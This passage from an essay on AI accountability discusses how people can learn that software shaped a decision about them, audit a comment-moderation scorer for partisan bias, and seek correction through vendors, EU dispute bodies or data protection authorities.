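Someone who wants to dispute a decision using a model's documentation first has to be told that software was involved. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' posts to give reasons when they remove one, and to disclose any use of automation. American federal agencies disclose much less. Hickok complains that the public knows little more than the names of the LLMs these agencies use. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes a lawsuit against several agencies that allegedly failed to hand over records on their use of AI in writing regulations. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in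 rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. If an agency used an LLM to sort thousands of public comments on a proposed rule, and it filed a farmer's objection under "support", the farmer would have no reason to look for a model card unless someone had told them about the LLM.

Next, she or someone helping her must be able to test the scorer. If the true rates are 5 and 15 percent, a test on 200 harmless comments from each party's supporters would detect the difference about nine times in ten. A newspaper reader can't easily do this alone, but a journalist or university group could if the company still runs the version in question and lets them submit comments. Once Perspective API closes, nobody outside Google will be able to reproduce a score it gave in 2025. Newspapers that want to be able to answer complaints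 should therefore keep the score, threshold and date for each comment they hold back.

She also needs someone with the power to correct the problem. Under the federal memo, people report biased outputs through a channel the vendor provides. Hickok objects that this lets the company receive the complaint about its own product and decide what to do. The Digital Services Act lets users of large social media sites take a dispute to an independent body, but the body's decision isn't binding and can take 90 days, by which time the election may be over. A newspaper's comment section probably falls outside that part of the law because it is a minor feature of the site.

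A person whose name is given the wrong political label in a European dataset has more recourse, because a data protection authority can order whoever holds the label to correct or erase it, and can fine them if they refuse. The data statement would help her report the mistake, since version 3 asks curators to name a contact for errors. But she would have to know that she was in the dataset, and researchers often don't have to tell people individually when that would take disproportionate effort.
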